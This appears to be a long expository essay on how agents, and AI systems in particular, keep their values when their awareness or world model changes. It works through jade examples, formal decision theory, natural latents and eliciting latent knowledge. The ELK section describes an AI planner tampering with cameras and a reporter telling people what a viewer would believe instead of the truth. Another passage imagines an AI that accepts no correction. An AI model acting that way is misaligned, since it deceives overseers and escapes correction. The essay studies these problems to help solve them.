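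Bolker's assumptions raise a further difficulty for agents that may be unaware of something. They allow every proposition to be split into finer ones, but the finer ones must already be on the agent's list, so splitting cannot introduce nephrite to an agent that has never conceived of it. They also require every proposition except the impossible one to have a positive probability. Mongin and Baccelli consider this an unwelcome restriction, while Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, consider it an advantage that an agent need not represent events it deems impossible. Under this requirement, the link between water bowls and yellow fever would not have been on the list of Karni and Vierø's Panama doctors. Its discovery would then be an expansion, whereas Karni and Vierø treat it as a change from zero to a positive probability.

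### Ends and means

A fall in the value of jade from 1 to 0.75 may come from a change in belief. People want some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. In Savage's theory, a person wants outcomes for their own sake and values acts as means to them. Jeffrey's desirability combines both kinds of value, because the news that a box holds jade is good partly for what the jade would lead to.

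Suppose the buyer is a trader who wants jade only to resell it. She used to believe that every piece would sell at a price worth 1 to her. Then she learns that nobody in her town will pay for jadeite, which makes up a quarter of the jade she expects. Jade is now worth 0.75 to her because her beliefs about her customers have changed, but nothing she wants for its own sake has changed. A collector who loves jade but finds that she doesn't care for jadeite can't explain her reaction by a change in belief like the trader's. Either she has discovered what she loved all along, or her basic values have changed.

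Economists' assumption that tastes stay fixed is easier to defend for basic values than for the utilities in their models. For example, the payment's utility can rise when the buyer learns that it would buy maw-sit-sit, without any change in what she ultimately cares about. Steele and Stefánsson hold only basic ends fixed, which is therefore a safer assumption.

The distinction also narrows the range of goals that an ontological crisis can affect. Laboratory staff might want a room at a certain temperature only to keep a cell culture alive. If they switched to quantum physics and wondered what "temperature" now meant, they could ask which conditions keep the culture alive. An agent whose utility function mentions only temperature can't do this, because its programmers made temperature, which is only a means for the staff, its final goal. Giving the agent the goal of keeping the culture alive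 would help, though "alive" would then need to keep its meaning.

### Observers and designers

Some early theorists considered the identification problem harmless because any probabilities and utilities that fit a person's choices will predict her other choices among the same acts equally well, whether or not they are really hers. Tsakas replies that people use beliefs for more than prediction. For example, an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to use the answer in her own decisions, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house.

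An agent's designer has even more reason to care, because she often has to set its probabilities and utilities separately. *Why can’t we use wrong probabilities in real life?* considers an entrepreneur who would feel more comfortable believing in a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion than in a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion, though the expected profit is the same. But in a limited model of the world, a false probability for one thing distorts the probabilities of others. According to the post, nobody knows a better way to learn the right combination of probability and utility than to get each right.

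Growing awareness gives a designer another reason. Imagine two agents that bet money on what the box holds. The plain agent gives jade a probability of 0.6 and plain stone 0.4, and values money equally in both states. The skewed agent gives jade 3/7 and plain stone 4/7, but values money twice as much if the box holds jade. For both agents, probability multiplied by the value of money gives a ratio of three to two between jade and plain stone, so they make the same bets. They would still do so if they learned that the box did not hold plain stone.

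Now their designer tells both agents that the box holds maw-sit-sit with a probability of 0.2, and gives money its ordinary value of 1 in that state. Both agents follow reverse Bayesianism. The plain agent bets as if the probability of maw-sit-sit were 0.2. The skewed agent's products of probability and the value of money are 0.686 for jade, 0.457 for plain stone and 0.2 for maw-sit-sit, so it bets as if the probability of maw-sit-sit were about 0.15. The designer could have prevented this by valuing money at about 1.43 in the new state, but only if she knew that the agent was skewed, which she could not have learned from its earlier bets.

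The accounts also imply different repairs. If an agent refuses good boxes because it underestimates how often they hold nephrite, opening more boxes will correct its estimate. If its designers assigned a utility of 1 to everything called jade when they wanted only nephrite, more evidence about the stones will just make it better at finding jadeite. Testing stones can't show it that the designers meant only nephrite.

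## Preferences over properties and reasons

A utility of 1 for "jade" doesn't record why the buyer wants jade. Suppose she wants it because it is tough, because she likes its colour, and because Chinese craftsmen carved ritual objects from it for thousands of years. If her utility function applied to these properties instead of to named stones, it could assign a utility to a stone she had never heard of, as long as she could find out which of them it had.

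Lancaster (1966), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, proposed that people want goods for their characteristics. A new good is then often a new bundle of familiar characteristics, so a person's old preferences already bear on it. The traditional theory, which Lancaster called "a remarkably empty one", starts afresh whenever a new good appears.

Karni and Vierø answer only part of his complaint, because their theory leaves open how much the buyer will like maw-sit-sit.

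### Scoring a stone

Suppose the buyer gives toughness a weight of 0.4 and colour and ritual history 0.3 each. A stone's utility is the sum of the weights of the properties it has. Chinese carvers worked nephrite for most of their history, so in this example jadeite has no ritual history. The buyer hears that maw-sit-sit has the colour of jade and assumes it has nothing else she values.

| | Tough (0.4) | Colour (0.3) | Ritual history (0.3) | Utility |
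|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nephrite | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Jadeite | yes | yes | no | 0.7 |
| Maw-sit-sit | no | yes | no | 0.3 |
| Plain stone | no | no | no | 0 |

If she gives maw-sit-sit a probability of 0.2 and takes all jade to be nephrite, the box is worth

0.48 × 1 + 0.32 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

She takes the box over the payment, which is worth 0.5. The box is better for her if the new stone's utility is above 0.1, and her weights already give it a higher utility than that, without any later choice. If she thinks there is an even chance that maw-sit-sit is also tough, its expected utility rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the box is worth 0.58.

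The payment has none of the three properties, so she also needs a weight of 0.5 for the property of being worth that much money. She can prefer a stone to jade if it has properties that she values in other things. If she gives fragrance a weight of 0.2, a fragrant stone with all of jade's properties has a utility of 1.2, which is higher than any average of her old utilities.

### Dietrich and List's theory

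Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, gave the idea a general form. They wanted to explain how people come to have their preferences and why those preferences change. Standard rational choice theory explains little about either, because it takes preferences as given and describes how to act on them.

In their theory, a person ranks a set of alternatives, which could be stones, cakes or whole ways the world might be. At any time only some properties of the alternatives make a difference to her. Dietrich and List call these *motivationally salient*, and M is the set of them. After an attack of gallstones, for example, someone may choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. Let M(x) be the set of salient properties that x has. Her preferences are *property-based* if there is a single ranking of sets of properties, the *weighing relation*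 ≥, such that in every state M

x ≽ y exactly when M(x) ≥ M(y).

The weighing relation stays fixed while M varies, so one ranking can account for preferences that seem to change. The buyer prefers nephrite to jadeite when she attends to all three properties, but she is indifferent between them when she wants a stone for a hammer and attends only to toughness.

Two axioms lead to this result:

- If two alternatives have the same salient properties, she is indifferent between them.
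- If more properties become salient but neither x nor y has any of them, her preference between x and y does not change.

The theorem assumes that whenever M₁ and M₂ are possible states for her, the set of properties they share is also a possible state. Under this assumption, her preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if they are property-based.

To see why, suppose that x has the same salient properties in state M as x′ has in state M′, and that y and y′ match in the same way. Neither x nor y has any property that is in M but not in M′, so by the second axiom she can stop attending to those properties without changing her preference between x and y. The same goes for x′ and y′ and the properties that are only in M′. This leaves a state in which only the properties common to M and M′ are salient. By the first axiom, she is indifferent there between x and x′ and between y and y′. She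 must therefore rank x against y in M as she ranks x′ against y′ in M′, so her preference depends only on which salient properties each option has.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, prove the same theorem for reasons, which they treat as propositions true of some alternatives and false of others. They also extend it to gambles. A weighing function W gives each combination of reasons a number, and the person ranks gambles by the expected value of W. This extension assumes *weak independence*: for every consistent combination of reasons, some alternative has exactly those reasons. Adding up weights, as in the table, is a special case in which each reason has the same weight whatever other reasons accompany it.

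Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to determine which properties are salient. On the simplest account they consider, a property is salient to a person as soon as she can tell the things that have it from the things that don't. Nobody prefers worlds with an even number of grains of sand, because nobody distinguishes worlds that way. M would then grow as a person's awareness grew. The version of the second axiom for gambles would play the same role for properties as invariant risk preferences does for consequences. Under that axiom, if the buyer discovered a property that none of jade, plain stone and money had, she would keep her ranking of all lotteries over the three.

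### Can old choices reveal the weights?

If the buyer has only ever chosen between jade, plain stone and money, her choices show that the three properties together are worth 1 and having none is worth 0. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 fit those choices just as well, and they would give maw-sit-sit a value of 0.8.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar problem in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. He regards their theory as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of decision analysts, with the added idea that the relevant properties vary from one situation to another. He imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which the colour of the cup is the only salient property predicts her choice equally well. Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List give no informative account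 of what makes a property salient. The omission matters little as long as coffee always comes in red cups, but the two models disagree about coffee in a blue cup, and they can disagree about a new good in the same way.

The buyer can narrow down her weights if she has met things that share only some of jade's properties, such as green glass. Dietrich and List's theory suggests another kind of evidence. On a day when only colour and money matter to her, jade is worth just the weight of its colour. She would be indifferent between jade and a gamble that gives her the payment with 60 per cent probability and plain stone otherwise, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But to use this evidence, an observer would have to know what mattered to her that day.

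Old choices may also fail to extend to new things at all. In an example from Dietrich and List, the market offers three cars. A Hummer is fast and big, a Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. A buyer who attends to speed and size prefers the Beetle to the hybrid, which shows that she ranks "fast" above "big". Her choices also show that she ranks "big" above "friendly" when she attends to size and friendliness, and "friendly" above "fast" when she attends to speed and friendliness. In each state, her preferences among the three cars are orderly. If a manufacturer now introduced three cars with one of the properties each, her weighing relation would rank them in a circle, so she would have to revise it.

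Weak independence excludes such circles by requiring that the one-property cars already be among the alternatives. This assumption is awkward for someone who is about to discover maw-sit-sit, the first stone she has known with jade's colour but none of its other relevant properties. The assumption is easier to accept if the alternatives include things she can only imagine. She could have imagined a soft green stone with no history and decided how much she would like it. When she heard of maw-sit-sit, she would then learn its name and have a reason to assign it a probability, but she would already have valued a stone of that kind.

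### Which discoveries the weights survive

Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, note that the literature treats awareness of an object separately from awareness of a concept. For example, a security guard can be aware of a robot as a physical object without knowing what model it is. The weights work well when the buyer becomes aware of a new object and already has the concepts that describe it, as happens in many expansions of awareness.

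Refinement also works well at first. Suppose she again gives nephrite a probability of 0.45 and jadeite 0.15. The box is worth 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.555, so she still takes it. If she adds maw-sit-sit at 0.2 and scales down the rest, the box is worth 0.504, which is only just enough for her to take it. She was right to give stones with all three properties a utility of 1, but wrong to think that everything called jade had them. So the discovery changes her beliefs about the stones but not her weights.

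But a discovery can also split a property. Chinese collectors long prized white "mutton-fat" nephrite above other kinds, while the jadeite best known in Europe is bright green. If the buyer had never distinguished the two colours, the 0.3 she assigned to "colour" could belong to white, to green or to both, just as the 1 she assigned to "jade" could belong to either mineral. If the 0.3 turns out to belong only to white, and the nephrite in the box is white, then the value of jadeite falls to 0.4, that of maw-sit-sit to 0 and that of the box from 0.504 to 0.408, so she now prefers the payment.

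A person may also value a property that she cannot name. *Partial Awareness* (2018) compares several conditions on the preferences of an agent who is unaware of some properties. Under one, she values two objects equally unless something she is aware of distinguishes them. A weaker condition lets her preferences depend on properties she is unaware of, and the paper argues that such preferences are not so uncommon. The buyer may always have favoured tough stones without having any concept of toughness. A designer who relied on her list of what she valued would then omit the property she weighted most.

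Chinese craftsmen also prized jade for its sound when struck. Suppose the buyer hears a piece ring for the first time. She has no existing weight for the sound, and the second axiom doesn't apply, because jade has this new property. If she gives the sound a weight of 0.2, jade is worth 1.2 and an even chance of jade is worth 0.6, so she is no longer indifferent between that chance and the payment. This violates invariant risk preferences, although she has behaved reasonably.

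Dietrich and List have a partial answer. They allow that the weighing relation may be only a set of dispositions, which the person may be unable to inspect, so the buyer may have been disposed all along to like the sound. That is plausible for a person, but not for an artificial agent with three hand-written weights. Another of their accounts of salience, in which a property motivates someone only when she understands what it is like, fits this case well. For example, a policymaker may know that a policy leads to war without grasping what war involves.

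A buyer may value a property that turns out not to exist. Suppose the third weight of 0.3 was on the protective power that people have long attributed to jade, instead of on ritual history, and the buyer then concludes that no stone has this power. The value of jade drops to 0.7 and that of the original box to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so she takes the payment. She could instead scale up the two remaining weights until they added up to 1, which would keep jade at 1 and the box at 0.6. A fixed weighing relation supports the lower values, because the discovery changes her beliefs about the stones and not how she weighs properties.

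That is a reasonable answer when only one of three weights is affected. It is much less helpful to a believer who judged every act solely by whether it obeyed God. If she loses her faith, no act has the property she valued, and the theory makes her indifferent between all of them.

The value of a combination of properties need not be the sum of their separate values. The buyer may care little about a fine colour unless the stone is also tough enough to carve. If colour alone is worth 0.05, the box with maw-sit-sit in it is worth 0.49 and she refuses it. Dietrich and List's general theory permits this, since W can assign any number to any combination. But three properties have eight combinations, and the values of jade and plain stone determine W for only two of them.

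Dietrich and List (2015) present recombining properties as a way to predict choices in unobserved situations. Such predictions need some limit on how properties interact. In *Where do preferences come from?* they consider a stronger version of their second axiom, under which newly salient properties do not change a preference whenever both alternatives have them or both lack them. This version makes the weighing relation *separable*, so that adding the same property to two combinations never changes their order. They decline to defend it in general, because one property's effect may depend on another.

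Even separability would not determine the buyer's choice. If she squares each total in the table, the ranking of the combinations of the three properties stays the same, so her preferences among stones are still separable. But maw-sit-sit is now worth 0.09 instead of 0.3, and the box is worth 0.498, just less than the payment. To compare a gamble with a payment, she needs to know how much she prefers one combination to another, as well as their order.

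### Properties have an ontology too

De Blanc's agent valued a property, temperature, but still lost track of its goal when it adopted quantum physics. Valuing things for their properties does not by itself prevent an ontological crisis, because the agent must also be able to recognize those properties in its new model.

Dietrich and List come close to this point in a second interpretation of their theory, which separates the modeller's ontology from the agent's. A *perception function* takes each thing in the modeller's ontology to the thing as the agent perceives it, and the agent has fixed preferences over what she perceives. Someone who can't tell a caffè latte from a flat white is indifferent between them. If she learns to tell them apart, she may prefer one, even though her preferences over what she perceives haven't changed. This has the form of de Blanc's U∘φ, with perception as φ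 and the weighing relation in place of U. Dietrich and List prefer this interpretation to treating every change of preference as ordinary learning about a finer list of outcomes, partly because a person who learned that way would need a positive probability for every outcome on the list and could not have been unaware of any.

In their version, though, the modeller has the complete list of things and knows which properties each has. Neither the jade buyer nor an agent's designer has such a list. The theory therefore moves the problem from things to properties.

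Defining preferences over properties can still help. The buyer who describes rocks only by their mineral proportions doesn't use the category "jade", but she can hit a rock to see whether it breaks and look at its colour. If a rock with 92 per cent jadeitic pyroxene is tough and green, she can tell that it is worth at least 0.7 without a cutoff for jade. She may be able to keep using a property she can test directly even when her theory of which things have it changes. If one property stops being usable, she can still choose by the others, whereas with only a utility for "jade" she would have nothing left to choose by. An agent that cares only about temperature gains much less from this.

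The buyer may also want toughness only as a means to something else, just as one might want a certain temperature only to keep a cell culture alive. In an example of Schwarz's, rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but the person cares about staying dry. If the buyer wants tough stone only because carvers can cut it thin, she can ask which rocks they can cut thin.

These replies are weakest for ritual history. No test on a rock shows whether people used that kind of stone in rituals, because the answer depends on which rocks count as the same kind. A rock that is 92 per cent pyroxene may have the history of jade, of Burmese jadeite or of neither. To score it, the buyer has to decide where each kind begins and ends, which is the decision about jade she had hoped to avoid.

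Colour has the opposite weakness. If being green means only that a stone looks green to her, a dealer can get the 0.3 by dyeing the stone, much as a photograph of smiling faces satisfies an agent that cares only about what its camera records. If it means that the stone is green all the way through, she has to infer its colour. The colour is then part of her model of the world, like the latent variables to which some alignment proposals attach values, and a new model may leave it out.

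## Alignment proposals for carrying values into a new world model

A buyer who values stones for their properties still has to find those properties in her new model of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, covers two forms of this difficulty. One is the ontological crisis itself. The other arises when a person builds an agent more intelligent than she is, and the agent must learn her goals although she is "not even using the right ontology". Since de Blanc published his map between models, alignment researchers have proposed ways to deal with both.

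### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake, not just the feeling of warmth. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends a default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X, rather than despair that the universe contains only moving particles and no heat. As a check, they can ask what they would value if they had grown up knowing the truth about heat and nobody had told them to worry about it.

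The article recommends this rule but does not claim to prove it. Someone who stops caring about warmth is as consistent as someone who comes to value particle motion, and neither wants to become the other. The article's argument is meant for people who have not yet settled on either view, and it is that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere isn't sensible.

The default values nephrite and jadeite equally, as de Blanc's map did, so both fail the jade buyer if she cares only about nephrite. The article gives a similar example, in which people had lumped together the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as "warmth". By default, they now value both kinds. The article offers no procedure for choosing which kind to keep valuing if they decide that the difference matters.

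The article treats explicit theories differently from feelings. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had decided that they valued the fluid itself. Its nearest equivalent in modern physics might be electricity, but it would be odd to start valuing that. They should go back to the feelings about warmth they had before adopting the theory and attach those to particle motion. A believer who equated goodness with God's will and then lost her faith could likewise return to the feelings that made the equation attractive. This helps her more than weighing properties, which left her indifferent between all acts.

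However, going back to earlier feelings could mean losing convictions worth keeping. The Christian belief that God created souls equal helped produce opposition to slavery, and a person who discarded every conviction that arose partly from a factual mistake might discard that opposition too. Arbital leaves open which convictions to keep. Going back is also not possible for an artificial agent with three hand-written weights, because it has no earlier feelings to return to.

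The default rule assumes refinement and fills the gap that Karni and Vierø's theory leaves when an old consequence splits. Going back to earlier feelings is closer to Steele and Stefánsson's practice of holding only basic ends fixed. It could work after a reconceptualization, because it connects the feelings directly to the new concepts without needing a correspondence between old and new.

### The pointers problem

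If the agent with the new model is assisting a person, it needs to know what that person's concepts refer to. The alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why this is hard in *The Pointers Problem*. He represents the person as an expected utility maximizer whose world model is a network of causally linked variables. Most of these variables are *latent*, meaning that she infers them rather than observing them. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent, since her eyes register only light. Her utility is a function of the variables in her model, including some she will never think about, such as the happiness of strangers. It depends on the variables' true values rather than her estimates, because she wants the strangers to be happy and not just to look happy to her.

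The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's world model. Sometimes none do. If she values the happiness of ghosts, an assistant can't make real ghosts happy, and merely convincing her that they are happy would miss the point. An assistant that adopts her model may make bad predictions, but her utility function may be undefined in the assistant's own, better model.

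Wentworth shows how some natural procedures fail:

- The assistant could show her pictures of possible worlds and ask her to rank them. If a genocide in a distant country doesn't appear in the pictures, she won't mark that world down. The assistant may then learn to prefer genocides that stay out of the news.
- It could ask her to rank its actions. She would have to predict their effects, and some actions may not fit into her model at all. A premodern thinker had no place in his for genetic engineering.
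- It could infer her values from her choices. But her choices depend only on her estimates, and they reveal nothing about how much she values people whom she can't affect.

The theory of unawareness seems well suited to this problem. In Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's model, every state in a richer space corresponds to one in a poorer space, so an assistant with the richer space could look up what each of its states means to a person with the poorer one. But the theorist supplies that correspondence, while Wentworth's assistant has to discover it. The model also doesn't cover concepts like ghosts that turn out to refer to nothing, because every state in the poorer space corresponds to at least one in the richer space, so an agent never finds that one of her old states was empty.

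Wentworth has some hope that concepts like "tree" can carry over to a new world model. Examining one tree tells you something about other trees, so an alien with a very different world model could still notice the pattern.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this hope into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with Λᴮ. The theorem makes these assumptions:

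- They make the same predictions: P(X₁, X₂) is the same in both models (*agreement on observables*).
- Each latent variable explains everything that connects the two observables. Given Λᴬ, X₁ and X₂ are independent in Alice's model, and given Λᴮ, they are independent in Bob's (*mediation*).

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λᴬ on their own. This condition is called *redundancy*. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

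Suppose Alice and Bob each receive two chips from opposite ends of the same stone. Both chips are green with probability 0.6 and grey with probability 0.4. Each chip has a random surface pattern unrelated to the other's. Alice's latent variable is whether the stone is jade or plain. It meets both conditions, since it can be determined from either chip and the chips are independent once it is known.

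Bob may describe stones however he likes, such as by their mineral proportions. If one of his descriptions left an even chance that the stone is green, his chips would be independent given that description, so he would assign probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to a green chip followed by a grey one. But he agrees with Alice that this never happens. The same reasoning excludes every probability except 0 and 1, so each of Bob's descriptions determines whether the stone is jade in Alice's sense.

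The converse is easy to prove. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once he knows X₁, learning X₂ can't tell him more about X₁. So if Λᴬ is a function of every latent variable Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂.

The first half of the proof uses Alice's redundancy but not her mediation, so it still applies after Damour's discovery. Suppose the agents get a test that distinguishes nephrite from jadeite. "Jade" no longer explains everything that connects the chips, because two chips from the same jade stone are either both nephrite or both jadeite. But each chip still reveals whether the stone is jade, so any model that fully explains the chips still determines whether the stone is jade.

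In the economic theory of unawareness, saying that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ means that a projection π maps Bob's possibilities to Alice's. The theorem therefore identifies concepts for which any replacement that meets its assumptions is a refinement, even if it looks like a reconceptualization. The buyer could then give each new possibility the utility of the old one it maps to as a default. She would still have to decide whether she values nephrite more than jadeite, because the theorem is about concepts and doesn't determine utilities.

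Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and chunks that are not too close together are nearly independent once the temperature is known. This is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature agent. The observables could be the readings of two thermometers, though not the exact positions of atoms, which the agent's quantum model lacks. A new theory that predicts the readings as well as the old one, and explains why they agree, must also determine the temperature.

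Real chips and thermometers are imperfect, so Wentworth and Lorell extend the theorem to approximate cases. They measure remaining uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a settled question. If Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation exactly, and each observable leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λᴬ, then Λᴮ leaves at most 2ε bits. In their example, Carol knows nothing about a coin's bias. She flips it 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

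The bound is weaker for small observations. If each chip shows the wrong colour 5 per cent of the time, one chip leaves about 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the stone. Bob's description might then leave up to 0.56 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty that Alice had before she saw any chips. Several chips from each end would give a tighter bound, which is why Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping observations.

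Some concepts have no guarantee of translation. Suppose Alice defines jade as rock with at least 90 per cent jadeitic pyroxene, and a rock has 92 per cent at one end and 88 at the other. A chip from either end is not enough to tell whether the whole rock is jade. A concept based on the rock's ritual history fails more completely, because no chip carries any trace of that history. Even where a translation exists, the agents have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

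The assumption that the agents make the same predictions is also fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents who disagree about a channel that carries a million-bit message. One is almost certain that the message arrives unchanged, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to it. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a million billion. Their models are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that de Blanc minimized, yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire message and the second's is empty.

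Constructing the latents differently partly fixes this example. The two agents then disagree by only about 100 bits over what each value of a latent implies. There is also a general bound on this disagreement, but it loosens as the number of variables grows. Some readers doubted that the result needed fixing. A short scientific paper can decide between two theories of the brain and change how researchers describe the whole system, so perhaps a small amount of evidence should sometimes be enough to replace a concept. That seems right for beliefs, but it is a problem for an agent whose goal refers to the old concept.

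Another open question is what makes a marker's redness the same thing as a car's. The buyer needs an answer if her weight for colour is to apply to stones she has never seen. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves a theorem motivated by this question but leaves the connection between the two for later. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, argues more generally that the literature has too few detailed examples and connects its mathematics to them too loosely.

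### Eliciting latent knowledge

Wentworth and Lorell ask when a translation exists, while Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to obtain one from a trained model whose inner workings nobody can read. In their setup, a predictor learns to forecast what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The predictor may contain information about the tampering, but its forecast includes only the good-looking sensor readings.

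*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, a problem it calls closely related to ontology identification. The basic strategy is to train a second system, the *reporter*, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions in human terms. People train it on questions whose answers they are confident about.

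Suppose the camera films the buyer's box, and the predictor forecasts that a thief will swap the jade for dyed glass. The buyer asks the reporter whether the box will still hold jade. A reporter that translates the predictor's state would answer no. Another kind of reporter would work out what a person watching the video would say, and answer yes. If the training videos are never misleading, both kinds answer correctly, so she can't tell from the training scores which kind she has.

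A mismatch between ontologies makes this worse. If the predictor tracks mineral proportions and has nothing corresponding to "jade", a translating reporter must contain a theory of which proportions count as jade. Generating the video from the predictor's model and then imitating a human viewer may be simpler, and training may favour the simpler method.

*Two challenges for ELK* raises the separate concern that it is hard to tell a system's beliefs from its other representations. A predictor might represent "the box holds jade" because it believes this, or because it is predicting what the next customer will think.

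Under Steele and Stefánsson's principle of Awareness Reflection, a person should defer to someone exactly like herself but more aware. The reporter would give the buyer access to the predictor, which is more aware than she is but not otherwise like her, so she has to check what the reporter tells her. The strategy also suits refinement best, because a question in her old vocabulary has a definite answer only if her concepts are functions of the predictor's. After a reconceptualization, an honest reporter might have to tell her that the question no longer has a definite answer.

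### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong focuses on what happens when an agent replaces one imperfect model with another. In *Model splintering formalism*, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. *Splintering* happens when the agent moves to a better model and its goal, or a safety rule its designers gave it, becomes ambiguous there. For example, the ideal gas laws treat a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure alike, but the van der Waals equation distinguishes them. Armstrong's other examples, in *“Generalised” models*, include the successive physics of Aristotle, Newton, relativity and quantum theory, and moral ideas such as the importance of honour.

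Armstrong thinks people extend their moral ideas from one imperfect model of the world to the next, and that an agent should learn to do the same. He therefore does not try to approximate a perfect final model. An idealized reasoner such as AIXI would not notice an ontological crisis. It would shift probability from programs that imitate classical physics to programs that imitate quantum physics, just as it updates on any other observation. An agent that compares the old and new models directly can tell when to be cautious or ask for help.

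The jade buyer's assistant could apply this idea by keeping several translations of her old utility function and acting only when they agree. The table shows four things she might have meant by giving jade a utility of 1. Each box holds jade with probability 0.6 and plain stone otherwise, and the payment is worth 0.5.

| Share of the jade that is nephrite | Both minerals worth 1 | Nephrite 1.2, jadeite 0.4 | Nephrite 1.33, jadeite 0 | Nephrite 1, jadeite 0 | What the assistant does |
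|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Takes the box |
| Three-quarters | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Asks her |
| Half | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Asks her |
| None | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | Asks her |

Asking helps if she has a preference that she never stated, but helps less if she has never formed one, and Armstrong wants an agent to distinguish these cases. The method also depends on noticing the change. Suppose engineers train an image classifier only on black cats and white dogs, and it learns to tell them apart by colour. It will then label a white cat as a dog, although the classifier's features are the same pixels and labels as before. Most neural networks have fixed features in this sense, so comparing feature sets would miss the problem.

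Dietrich's framework also covers changes that are neither expansions nor refinements, but it uses an all-knowing observer, the kind of ideal that Armstrong avoids. Armstrong's formalism can describe a reconceptualization because it lets the two sets of features differ completely. The assistant in the table could not handle one, however, because it needs a list of candidate translations, and the buyer who adopts mineral proportions has one candidate for each possible cutoff.

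### Do trained networks share concepts?

All these proposals would be easier to apply if different minds tended to form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell think they largely do, and several kinds of evidence support this view. Babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have a short list of things it might mean. Researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks. Engineers can merge separate networks into one that works, and Huh and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that modern networks converge on common internal representations. Merging is the weakest evidence, because networks that started as copies of the same original will share concepts for that reason.

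*Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (2025) looked for a shared representation of music. It asked a language model for genres in many wordings, such as "Queue up some" followed by the genre's name, and plotted the answers in a space of features fixed in advance. The positions were consistent overall but shifted with the wording. The researchers take the link between wording and position as further evidence that the space reflects the model's internal representation. The result is modest because the researchers chose the features, and a model can place jazz correctly on their scale without using that scale itself.

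*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports a negative result from a more controlled experiment. The researchers generated sentences from a formal grammar, so they knew which concepts each sentence contained. They fed these sentences to a language model and trained *featurizers* on its internal activity. A featurizer converts that activity into a list of separate features, ideally one for each concept. The researchers made pairs of concepts increasingly correlated to test whether the featurizers would find the concepts or only the correlation. For example, if every sentence about jade also mentioned green, one feature might stand for either.

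Each feature typically responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. But when the researchers changed features one at a time, a single change often affected many concepts, even in idealized settings. *From Isolation to Entanglement* concludes that correlations between features and concepts are not enough to show that a feature controls only one concept. A designer who found a feature that responded to jade and attached a utility to it could not assume that she had isolated jade.

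Neither experiment compares the concepts of two networks, so they don't test convergence directly. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* is pessimistic about how well models' concepts match people's, and argues that existing human languages are not adequate for describing what models have learned. It proposes coining new words for models' concepts. This would enlarge the human's ontology instead of translating the machine's into it, much as hearing of maw-sit-sit enlarged the buyer's.

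### How much does a bad translation cost?

An agent might do well enough with an imperfect translation of its values. Peter McCluskey's post *Ontological Crises* (2018) provides a good test of this idea, though he doesn't argue for it. He imagines an AI whose programmer thought in Newtonian terms and told it that only people who exist at present matter morally. The programmer has died, and the AI accepts corrections from nobody else. It now uses relativity and has to make decisions about people in other galaxies, but in relativity, observers who move differently disagree about what is happening far away "now".

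McCluskey lists six ways the AI might reinterpret the rule. The table applies them to people in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away.

| People who count | Result for Andromeda |
|---|---|
| Those already born, judged by the AI's own motion | The cutoff moves back and forth by about eight years as the Earth turns |
| Those already born, judged by one standard frame of reference | The cutoff is fixed, but the choice of frame looks arbitrary |
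| Those whose birth could already have sent light to the AI | Nobody born there in the last 2.5 million years counts |
| Those whose birth a signal sent now would reach too late | Everyone born there in the next 2.5 million years counts |
| Everyone, whenever they are born | The AI has rejected the programmer's view |
| Whoever the programmer would have included if he had given up his view | The AI has to guess |

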